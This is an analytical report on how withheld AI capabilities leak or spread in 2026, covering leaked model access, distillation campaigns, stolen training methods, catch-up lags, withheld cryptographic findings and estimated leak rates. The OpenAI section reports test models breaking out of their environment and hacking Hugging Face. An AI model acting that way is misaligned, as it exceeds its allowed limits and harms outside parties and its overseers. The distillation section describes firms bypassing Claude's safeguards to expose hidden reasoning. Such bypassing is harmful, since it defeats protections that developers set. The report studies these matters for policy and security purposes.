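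Reports in June that people in China were reselling access to Mythos are best treated as unconfirmed. A reseller can advertise one model and connect customers to a cheaper one, and a customer who has never used the real Mythos has little to compare it with. A test by somebody with legitimate access, or a match between the resold answers and Anthropic's records, would be good evidence that the access was real. If the reports are true, this was a second access leak, potentially larger than the first because resellers want as many customers as they can get. Anthropic could still end it by finding and closing the accounts the resellers used.

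### OpenAI's models, July to September

In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). OpenAI later conceded that it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A leak rate does not measure events like this one, in which a withheld capability acts outside the company without anyone having taken it.

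On 1 September OpenAI announced that it would soon release its model Astra broadly. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the model had reached what OpenAI called a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity, so at first only trusted testers would get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic already had much the same arrangement, in which the public can use a model but not all of its capabilities.

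This makes holding times harder to define, because Astra's release left some of its abilities restricted, whereas GPT-2 was either public or not. The holding time for those abilities continues until OpenAI lifts the restriction or someone bypasses it. Such partial releases also make a secret theft less valuable, because the thief gains only the abilities that the public version lacks.

### Stronger models kept inside

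By November, Anthropic and OpenAI both had models that they had not released in any form. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. It was a response to OpenAI, which had published its own figures two weeks earlier and proposed that developers use them to set common limits on progress. The last points on Anthropic's charts represent three internal models, from August, September and November, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese article about Kaplan's post. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. OpenAI's chart also included an unreleased model from November.

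Competitors learned these closely guarded figures because the holders chose to publish them. Competitors can tell from them roughly how far ahead the internal models are, but not how to build one. In Bostrom's terms, the figures are closer to an idea hazard than to a data hazard, since a competitor learns mainly that such progress is possible.

The four internal models cannot all be counted as withheld because of danger. A developer may also keep a model back because it is still testing it, because the model is too expensive to run for millions of customers, or because it wants to use the model in its own research first. But by the end of November, danger was at least part of the reason. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.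 Anthropic had also put off training its next model, which Lotz (2026) treated as the main news in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

A delay in training prevents a leak for as long as it lasts, because nobody can steal a model that Anthropic has not trained. A pause in releases raises the risk, because a finished model stays on the company's servers for longer, which gives thieves more time to steal it. The model also becomes more valuable to a thief, because the public has nothing as good.

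Some outsiders see confidential information about such models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusually close access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to take out confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". So Anthropic was protecting a competitive advantage as well as guarding against misuse, and giving METR access added to the number of people who could leak the information. Without such access, however, outsiders could not have checked Anthropic's account.

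The public record of withheld models is incomplete. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Their number, names and developers are not public. Any leak rate calculated for frontier models therefore omits some holder-years and possibly some leaks.

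### The cryptographic findings

Anthropic at first published its models' discoveries about cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither threatened any system in use. On 30 November the company published another attack, on some of the mathematics behind post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser judged that threatening current systems that way would take computing resources "of astronomical proportions".

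The findings Anthropic and OpenAI withheld are different because they affect systems people rely on now. The NSA confirmed this in a 2 December statement quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Anthropic seems to publish attacks that have no practical target and withhold those that do. This rule is sensible, but it lets outsiders infer something from the company's silence.

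VandeHei reports that the two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics that could help break encryption. Private talks about this had gone on since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If this is accurate, a thief would get something closer to a design than a finished tool, and would need a great deal of computing power to use it.

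The NSA asked the companies to pause the work, and accounts differ on how fully they complied. Reuters' sources, in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, said that all three had paused. Anthropic's work had reportedly been on hold since October, and Google's had almost stopped in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. The companies' joint statement of 5 December announced no pause and defended the research. These accounts can all be true, since a company may comply with a request while publicly disputing the reasoning behind it.

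In the week before the joint statement, news organisations reported the pause at OpenAI and then the NSA's part in it. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the government's warnings, together with rumours that AI was about to solve a famous mathematical problem, left even security experts unsure how serious the danger was. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

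Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using elliptic curves or RSA, the public-key method from 1977. His advice probably narrowed the search only slightly for anyone trying to rediscover the weaknesses. Post-quantum standards exist mainly to replace these two methods, so a competent cryptographer would have looked there anyway.

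No method is known to have got out, so none of this was a leak of the capability. As with the H5N1 papers, people told reporters how officials were handling the secret, but the technical details stayed confidential. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to say exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders can't calculate a holding time, though it seems to be a matter of months.

Rediscovery may be the greater threat to the secret. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a fairly short period by testing similar models for the same purpose. Their shared purpose weakens this as evidence of rediscovery, as it did for the two H5N1 groups, and the weaknesses they found may not overlap. Still, a third developer with an equally strong model would presumably test it the same way.

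*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes between disclosing a discovery carefully and slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser supports keeping dangerous findings confidential while defenders prepare. But she argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories, and that a pause by legitimate researchers would therefore not stop an adversary from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the two AI developers that quoted her have an interest in continuing their research, but these interests don't affect whether her argument is sound.

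There is also a reasonable case for a pause. Intelligence officials worry that China could steal the companies' work, according to VandeHei. Research that nobody has done cannot be stolen. A pause is therefore useful if theft is likely to come before rediscovery, but it mostly delays the defenders if rediscovery would come first. GCHQ could not tell in 1976 which would happen first, and the companies are not obviously better able to tell now. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview broadcast on 6 December that the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking research.

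The NSA was considering rules that would go further. Reuters' sources said these could require security clearances for sensitive work, limit customers' ability to look for cryptographic weaknesses, and give the NSA a first look at any significant finding. Clearances might exclude some people who would leak, though Joshua Schulte of the CIA had one. The first look would mean that the NSA also held each secret. The agency is skilled at handling such material, but it lost EternalBlue and has its own reasons for wanting to read other people's messages.

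Unlike an unpatched software flaw, these weaknesses already have a remedy, which is to move to the post-quantum standards. But the secret will remain valuable after organisations have moved. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read once they can. Somebody who obtained the method in 2030 could still use it on messages sent in 2026, so the companies may have to protect these findings for many years after they stop endangering new traffic.

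### Whether anyone has stolen the weights

No confirmed theft of a withheld frontier model's weights is publicly known as of early December 2026. The *International AI Safety Report* had found none by December 2025. The US government's September 2026 warning was about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the government accused six Chinese companies of using distillation to extract abilities from American models.

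| What the developer withheld | What got out in 2026 | Route | Could the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of Mythos | Draft material | Accidental publication | No |
| Claude Code's source code | The code | Accidental publication | No |
| Mythos Preview | Use of the model for at least two weeks | A contractor's access, helped by an earlier intrusion elsewhere | Yes, for future use |
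| Mythos Preview | Resold access, unconfirmed | Unknown | Yes, for future use |
| Cryptographic findings | Their existence and general subject | Announcements and press reports | No |
| Weights of withheld frontier models | Nothing known | None known | No |

The last row is the least certain. The public heard about the Discord group because someone showed Bloomberg the model. A government that had copied the weights would not do that. Anthropic might not notice such a theft or might prefer not to disclose it. OpenAI kept the 2023 intrusion into its staff forum from the public for more than a year.

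The absence of any known theft after eight months is only mild evidence that Mythos's weights have not been stolen, because the delays in the exploit cases suggest that a theft could go unreported for longer than that. Buckeye's use of NSA-linked tools went unreported for about three years. If a theft takes three years on average to become public, with the same chance on any day, then a theft of Mythos on 7 April would have had a 20% chance of coming to light by 6 December (1 − exp(−0.67/3)). If the average delay were only one year, the chance would be 49%.

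## Reaching a withheld capability without the model: copied outputs, stolen methods and catch-up

Anthropic could lose its monopoly on what Mythos can do even if nobody has stolen the model's weights. Another developer could train its own model on the answers of a model related to Mythos, steal Anthropic's methods, or catch up through its own research. Most of the public evidence concerns Chinese companies, which make the best open-weight models and which Anthropic bars from using Claude.

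### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on the answers. Suppose the teacher answers question x with the words y1, y2, y3 and so on. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −[log p(y1 | x) + log p(y2 | x, y1) + log p(y3 | x, y1, y2) + …]

where p is the probability the student gives to each word after reading the question and the words before it. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains.

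A student model learns more from an answer that includes the teacher model's reasoning, because it then learns the steps as well as the result. Claude therefore gives users only a summary of its reasoning, though some companies have found ways to make it write out the full version. One of them tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, and the company used those that worked in a larger campaign. A teacher model can also write practice tasks for the student and grade its attempts.

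Distillation does not copy the teacher's weights, so the student's own size and earlier training still limit it. It does not copy the teacher's safeguards either. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's own experiments considerably improved a student's programming, data analysis and reasoning, with fewer exchanges than Chinese companies had collected. Distillation could also help a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects.

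If that is right, filtering dangerous topics out of a public model's answers gives a developer only partial protection. However, Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on their chips, so independent confirmation would be useful.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

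*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a June letter to American lawmakers in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
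| Alibaba (June letter) | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| Alibaba (September report) | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two groups |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
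| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The two Alibaba counts overlap, so they can't be added together. They average about 640,000 exchanges a day in the first period and 1.6 million in the second, though some of the increase may be because Anthropic got better at recognising Alibaba's traffic.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if they came from their own models. This gave them training material, but it also sent their customers' secrets, including working passwords for a Russian government database, to an American company.

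A developer can obtain a model's outputs without having an account. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. According to Uren, a grey market sells Claude access to Chinese professors, students and programmers, often at 70% to 90% below the official price, and some sellers make extra money from the conversation logs. Closing accounts held by AI companies would not stop this supply.

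The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed reported the February accusations. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, by 25 June. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, who attributed the allegations to American anxiety about losing technological dominance. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

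Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, payment details and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check these records. In September, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), reached a similar conclusion in a joint advisory, which describes distillation as the core of the companies' strategy.

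Some of the agencies' details are unreliable. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The campaigns themselves are still credible, since OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation. But the mistake is a reason to be cautious when the agencies say which model a company copied, as they do for a model closely related to Mythos.

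### Withheld models and their released siblings

Distillation requires a model's answers, so nobody can distil a model with no outside users unless they steal stored answers from the developer. A model with few users is nearly as well protected. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 by September. The Discord group could have saved the answers it received, but a handful of people would have struggled to collect millions of them without attracting attention.

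The release of Fable 5 weakened this protection. Fable is in the same class as Mythos, and anyone who pays for it can collect examples of its general reasoning. Anthropic was selling those examples, so training another model on them would be a leak only if that model also acquired the hacking or biological abilities that Anthropic was withholding.

Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to get the hacking abilities directly by collecting Fable's solutions to hacking exercises, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. Fable's safeguards therefore worked, but a company that wants to train on another model's outputs can choose whichever strong model has the weakest safeguards.

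Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a disputed case. In July the White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The three agencies repeated the claim in September. China's government rejected it and said the country's AI industry had made its own progress (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Researchers quoted by Shen (2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*) pointed to the lack of evidence, and some cited K3's own technical innovations.

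Moonshot may have trained K3 on some of Fable's answers, but nobody has published proof. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, objected that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. In a post reported by Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, he joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record. His dates leave out the three days in June when Fable was first on sale, and a developer can add distilled answers near the end of training, which takes far less time than training a model from scratch. Still, two weeks is short, and Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot as copying mainly Opus models. If Moonshot did use Fable's answers, K3 does not seem to have gained much of Fable's hacking skill, because it did poorly when two governments tested it that month.

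### Stolen methods

A rival could also steal the knowledge of how to build such a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Someone who steals a better training method still needs chips, data and engineers to build a model, but can use the method in every model they build afterwards.

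Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, based on language models from 2012 to 2023. After t months of progress, a developer therefore needs only a fraction

2^(−t/8)

of the original amount, which is 35% after one year and 12.5% after two. A rival whose methods were two years out of date could in principle steal everything it had missed and train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing. A real thief would rarely get everything, and the rate may have changed since 2023.

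Methods seem to have mattered a great deal in 2026. Kaplan wrote in December that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders typically overestimated the amount. This makes stolen methods more valuable, because a rival that had them would need less computing power than people assumed. But Kaplan called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, probably because researchers need so much of it to test new ideas.

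Methods are also harder to guard than weights. A company can keep the weights on a few servers and control who copies them, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of the many employees who need to know them to do their jobs. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

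RAND listed 44 ways to steal such knowledge and asked 20 experts how feasible the methods were. The experts thought even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could use several, such as finding exposed passwords or approaching former employees. These are opinions about what is possible, so we can't calculate a leak rate from them. The study's main remedy is to divide the information so that few people know all of it. At the highest levels of security, this would mean restricting researchers' travel and communication, which would probably slow their work.

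The best-documented theft of AI trade secrets took place at Google. In May 2022 an engineer, Linwei Ding, began copying confidential files while planning an AI business in China. He pasted their contents into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a private account. Google noticed in December 2023, about 19 months later. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The files mainly described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, so a recipient would have needed a lot of money and skill to use them.

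A dispute at xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is less clear. In August 2025 the company sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. xAI also sued OpenAI, but in February 2026 a judge dismissed that complaint because it did not adequately allege misconduct by OpenAI itself. The judge allowed xAI to revise the complaint. The dismissal did not settle whether the engineer had misused anything.

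In both cases the employer could cite copied files as evidence. An engineer who explains a method from memory to a new employer leaves no such evidence, so court cases probably reveal only a small part of the information that moves between companies.

### How far behind the followers are

A rival may be able to reproduce a withheld model without theft or distillation, as the students who replicated GPT-2 did. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has measured how long catching up takes. It combines many benchmarks into a single score, notes when an American model first reaches a given score, and counts the months until a Chinese one does. In January 2026 it put the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. In October 2025 it had used a similar method to estimate that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones. The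 second figure is lower partly because it includes American open-weight models such as Meta's.

If the lag is four to 14 months, a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, between August 2026 and June 2027. The average lag would put the match in early November 2026. These dates are only a rough guide, because Epoch's score measures general ability, not hacking. It also compares only publicly available models, and rivals are further behind the models that Anthropic and OpenAI keep internal.

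The best direct evidence on hacking is from July, when British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model. One test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model given a flaw can build a complete working exploit for it, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3's overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The American models were unnamed, so Mythos may not have been among them. The test came three and a half months after Mythos was announced, less than the shortest lag Epoch had found.

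No open-weight model is publicly known to have matched Mythos Preview on such tests since. Later scores may be harder to interpret. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before publishing the weights. A low score for the published model would not show that Moonshot lacked the ability, because the company might be withholding a stronger version. People who download the weights may also be able to train some of the missing ability back in.

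Past lags may be a poor guide to future ones if the leading companies have sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied 13 of OpenAI's models and found that a measure of their prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times faster. As an illustration, followers who continued at the old pace would need seven months to match each month of progress at the frontier, so their lag would grow by six months every month.

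Followers are unlikely to stand still like that, since they can use many of the same methods and AI tools. The figures also come from one company's models, tested on its own code, and prediction error does not directly measure hacking skill. Still, the figures make it risky to assume that a withheld model will lose its advantage after seven months because earlier models did.

### Was Mythos "not uniquely good"?

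In June more than 100 security experts and executives, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the US government to lift its order on Anthropic's models. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* quotes their letter, which called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many signers regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security work. If the signers were right, someone who stole Mythos would gain little beyond what other models already offer.

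The same article reported on government tests of Mythos. Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that the model broke into almost all of the government's classified systems, "not in weeks but in hours". He attributed the claim to the head of the NSA, and an official separately confirmed that Mythos had found flaws in classified systems. These results show that the model was dangerous, but not that it was unique, because nobody reported how other models performed against the same systems.

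The July comparison with Kimi K3 is more useful. K3 scored less than half as much as the top American models, so an open-weight model was then a poor substitute for the best closed ones. The letter is more convincing about Mythos's American competitors, because by September OpenAI had placed its Astra model in its "critical" category for cybersecurity. A thief without access to any of these closed models would have gained a good deal from Mythos in the summer of 2026, while a customer of a rival American developer might have gained much less.

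### Restrictions on remote chips

Chinese developers have partly avoided American export controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

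Slower releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as the last. A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one a year. The newest public Moonshot model would therefore be about three months further behind, and probably more, because Moonshot would also have less computing power for each model.

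The effect could be smaller if the US government grants many licences, or if Chinese companies get enough chips made in China. Better methods can also make up for missing chips. At the rate in the RAND study, about eight months of algorithmic progress would offset the loss of half a company's computing power. A company short of chips therefore has a stronger reason to steal methods. Distillation might become more attractive too, although Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips.

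## Leak rates estimated from the collected cases

The table compares the thirty-eight cases so far that have enough detail. It omits commercial source code and company documents because hardly any of those leaks have a known starting date. "Up to" and "under" mark upper limits. Most of the times for AI models are measured from the announcement, so the true times are longer.

| Capability | Holder | Holding time | How secrecy ended | Route |
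|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons released per fission | Columbia group | 5 weeks | Rediscovery | – |
| Carbon measurement | Columbia group, then US | About 5 years | Release | – |
| MAUD report | Britain | 3 months | Leak | Insider |
| Plutonium bomb design | US | Under 1 year | Leak | Insider |
| Hydrogen bomb principle | US | Up to about 4 years | Rediscovery | – |
| Zippe's centrifuge | Soviet Union | Up to 10 years | Leak | Insider |
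| Urenco centrifuges | Urenco | Unknown | Leak | Insider |
| 1960s warhead design | China | Over 30 years | Leak | Authorised recipient |
| Public-key encryption (idea) | GCHQ | 6.4 years | Rediscovery | – |
| Cocks's method | GCHQ | 3.4 years | Rediscovery | – |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, NSA | About 16 years | Rediscovery | – |
| RC4 | RSA Data Security | About 7 years | Leak | Authorised recipient or product |
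| A5/1 (full cipher) | Phone industry | About 12 years | Leak | Product |
| Access-card cipher | Card's maker | 14 years | Leak | Product |
| TETRA ciphers | ETSI, manufacturers | About 26 years | Leak | Product |
| H5N1 details | Kawaoka's group | At least 0.6 years | Release | – |
| H5N1 details | Fouchier's group | At least 0.8 years | Release | – |
| Botulinum "type H" sequence | Its discoverers | Up to 2 years | Release | – |
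| Data on redesigned toxins | Microsoft-led team | Over 1 year | Still held | – |
| Flash exploits | Hacking Team | Unknown | Leak | Intrusion |
| EternalBlue | NSA | Up to about 5 years | Leak | Unknown |
| Tools used by Buckeye | Probably NSA | Unknown | Leak | Probably observed use |
| Exploit copied by APT31 | NSA | About 1 year | Leak | Observed use or intrusion |
| Vault 7 tools | CIA | Varied | Leak | Insider |
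| Eight exploit components | Trenchant | Varied | Leak | Insider |
| Coruna | Unconfirmed | Under 2 years | Leak | Unknown |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | Up to 6 months | Rediscovery | – |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 7 months | Rediscovery | – |
| DALL-E 2 | OpenAI | 4 months | Rediscovery | – |
| OPT-175B | Meta | At least 10 months | No known leak | – |
| Stable Diffusion | Stability AI | A few weeks | Leak | Probably authorised recipient |
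| NovelAI's image model | Anlatan | 3 days | Leak | Intrusion |
| LLaMA | Meta | Up to 3 months | Leak | Probably authorised recipient |
| Miqu | Mistral | 4 months | Leak | Authorised recipient |
| Sora (access) | OpenAI | 9 months | Leak | Authorised recipient |
| Mythos Preview (access) | Anthropic | Under 1 day | Leak | Insider |
| Mythos Preview (weights) | Anthropic | At least 8 months | Still held | – |
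| Cryptographic weaknesses | Anthropic, OpenAI | Months | Still held | – |

Each row is one incident, regardless of how much leaked. *The Coruna Leak* (2026) reports five complete ways of taking over an iPhone in the Coruna kit, but they spread together, so they count as one leak.

### Routes and median holding times

Insiders were responsible for 7 of the 22 leaks and authorised recipients for 5. Another 4 came from products or observed use, 2 came from intrusions, and 4 have an unknown or disputed route. People the holder had trusted caused 12 of the 18 leaks with a known route, or two-thirds. That share may be too high, because prosecutors name insiders in court, while a foreign service that breaks in quietly may never be noticed.

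The medians below are rough estimates from this table alone, and treat each upper or lower limit as the actual time.

| Family | Leaks | Rediscoveries | Releases | Still held | Median time to leak or rediscovery (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear designs | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 years (6 dated cases) |
| Ciphers | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 years (7 cases) |
| Biology methods | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | None |
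| Exploits | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 years (3 cases) |
| AI models and findings | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 months (9 cases) |

These figures are sensitive to small changes in assumptions. If A5/1's secrecy is counted as ending in 1994, when its outline leaked, the median for ciphers drops from 12 years to 7.

### Why the medians are too short

The exploit row lists seven leaks and no secrets that held, because outsiders usually can't list the exploits that stayed secret. The median age therefore covers only secrets known to have leaked, and it is much lower than the expected life of a secret chosen at random.

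Suppose 100 secrets each have a leak rate of 0.05 a year, which gives them a half-life of 14 years. After 10 years, about 39 will have leaked, half of them within the first 4.4 years. An observer who knew only about the leaks would conclude that such secrets last about four years, less than a third of the true half-life.

This problem is extreme for the AI median. Developers have withheld language models over fears of misuse only since 2019, so no such model could have taken 20 years to leak, however good its security.

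Survival analysis deals with part of the problem by counting each censored case for as long as it was observed. The table below applies the Kaplan–Meier method to the imaginary group of five holders described at the start.

| Years | Event | Holders under observation | Estimated chance that a secret lasts longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Leak | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 5 | Release | 4 | 80% |
| 7 | Leak | 3 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
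| 10 | Still held | 2 | 53% |
| 15 | Still held | 1 | 53% |

The release of one secret does not lower the estimated share still kept, but that secret is counted among the five at year 3 and no longer counted by year 7. More than half of such secrets should last 15 years. The median for only the two secrets that leaked is 5 years.

However, this method can account for secrets that haven't leaked yet only if they are on the list, and most of the secrets that were kept are missing from the 38 cases. RAND could use it on exploits because one group had supplied both exploits that had become public and ones that were still secret. A survival curve for the 38 cases would look precise but greatly overstate how quickly secrets leak.

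### Which cases belong in the same rate

Pooling all 22 leaks would give a larger sample, but the cases are very different. Someone who obtains a leaked bomb design still has most of the work to do. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) counts only nine nuclear-armed states and attributes much of the past success in detecting new weapons programmes to how hard fissile material is to get and how visible the plants are. The only comparable bottleneck for model weights is computing hardware. Excluding the data on redesigned toxins, the biology cases contain no leaks and about three holder-years. For the ciphers in products, the timing of leaks depended mainly on when somebody took an interest.

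Exploit stockpiles are the closest comparison for weights, and the only family here with a denominator that anyone could defend, if roughly.

### A leak rate for exploit stockpiles

Five known losses in 120 holder-years, to take round numbers, would give

r = 5/120 = 0.042 a year

A common Bayesian method gives a 95% interval of about 0.016 to 0.091. The stricter method used for the two-leak example at the start gives 0.014 to 0.097. At the lower limit of that interval, there is a 2.5% chance of five or more losses, and at the upper limit there is the same chance of five or fewer.

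The number of leaks depends on which cases are included. Four organisations are known to have lost a substantial part of a stockpile since 2013: the NSA, the CIA, Hacking Team and Trenchant. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the CIA's loss the largest data loss in the agency's history. The tools copied by Buckeye and APT31 also leaked, but as single items, and Coruna may be part of Trenchant's loss rather than a separate case.

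The number of holders is much less certain. Eleven organisations named in the cases above probably had large stockpiles, counting Russia and China as one holder each. They are Russia, China, the four that had losses, GCHQ, Unit 8200, the Australian Signals Directorate, NSO Group and Zerodium. That gives at most 154 holder-years over the 14 years from 2013 to 2026.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, keeps a broader count of countries suspected of sponsoring hacking. *CFR Tracker Documents Rise in States Sponsoring Cyberattacks* named 16 when the think tank's database began, and the *Cyber Operations Tracker* has since raised the number to 34. Because these figures count only countries, a leak rate based on either one should include only the two government losses in its numerator.

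| Holders counted | Holder-years | Large losses | Rate a year (rough estimate) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 named organisations | 154 | 4 | 0.026 | 0.007 to 0.067 |
| 16 states | 224 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| 34 states | 476 | 2 | 0.004 | 0.0005 to 0.015 |

The rate in the top row is probably too high. Hacking Team and Trenchant are well known partly because they leaked, and the period begins in the year when someone may have copied the NSA's tools. Starting in 2005, as the tracker does, would add up to 88 holder-years and none of these four losses, which could lower the rate to about 0.017. The rate in the bottom row is almost certainly too low, because the tracker includes countries suspected only of defacing websites or flooding them with traffic, which takes no stockpile, and because four countries account for 77% of the operations.

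Companies are the largest gap in the state counts. Google linked surveillance vendors to 15 of the 42 zero-days it could attribute in 2025, more than it linked to state espionage groups (Cybersecurity Dive). *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) lists 561 entities in the spyware market, but that figure can't serve as the denominator for a leak rate because it includes investors, individuals and holding companies. Only 4 of the 130 entities added in that edition were vendors.

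The most reasonable estimate from these cases seems to be 0.01 to 0.03 large losses per holder-year, not counting leaks that nobody found. Including the single tools and Coruna would raise the rate in the top row to 7/154, or 0.045.

### Allowing for undetected leaks

If outsiders hear about only a share of all leaks, then

true rate = observed rate ÷ share detected

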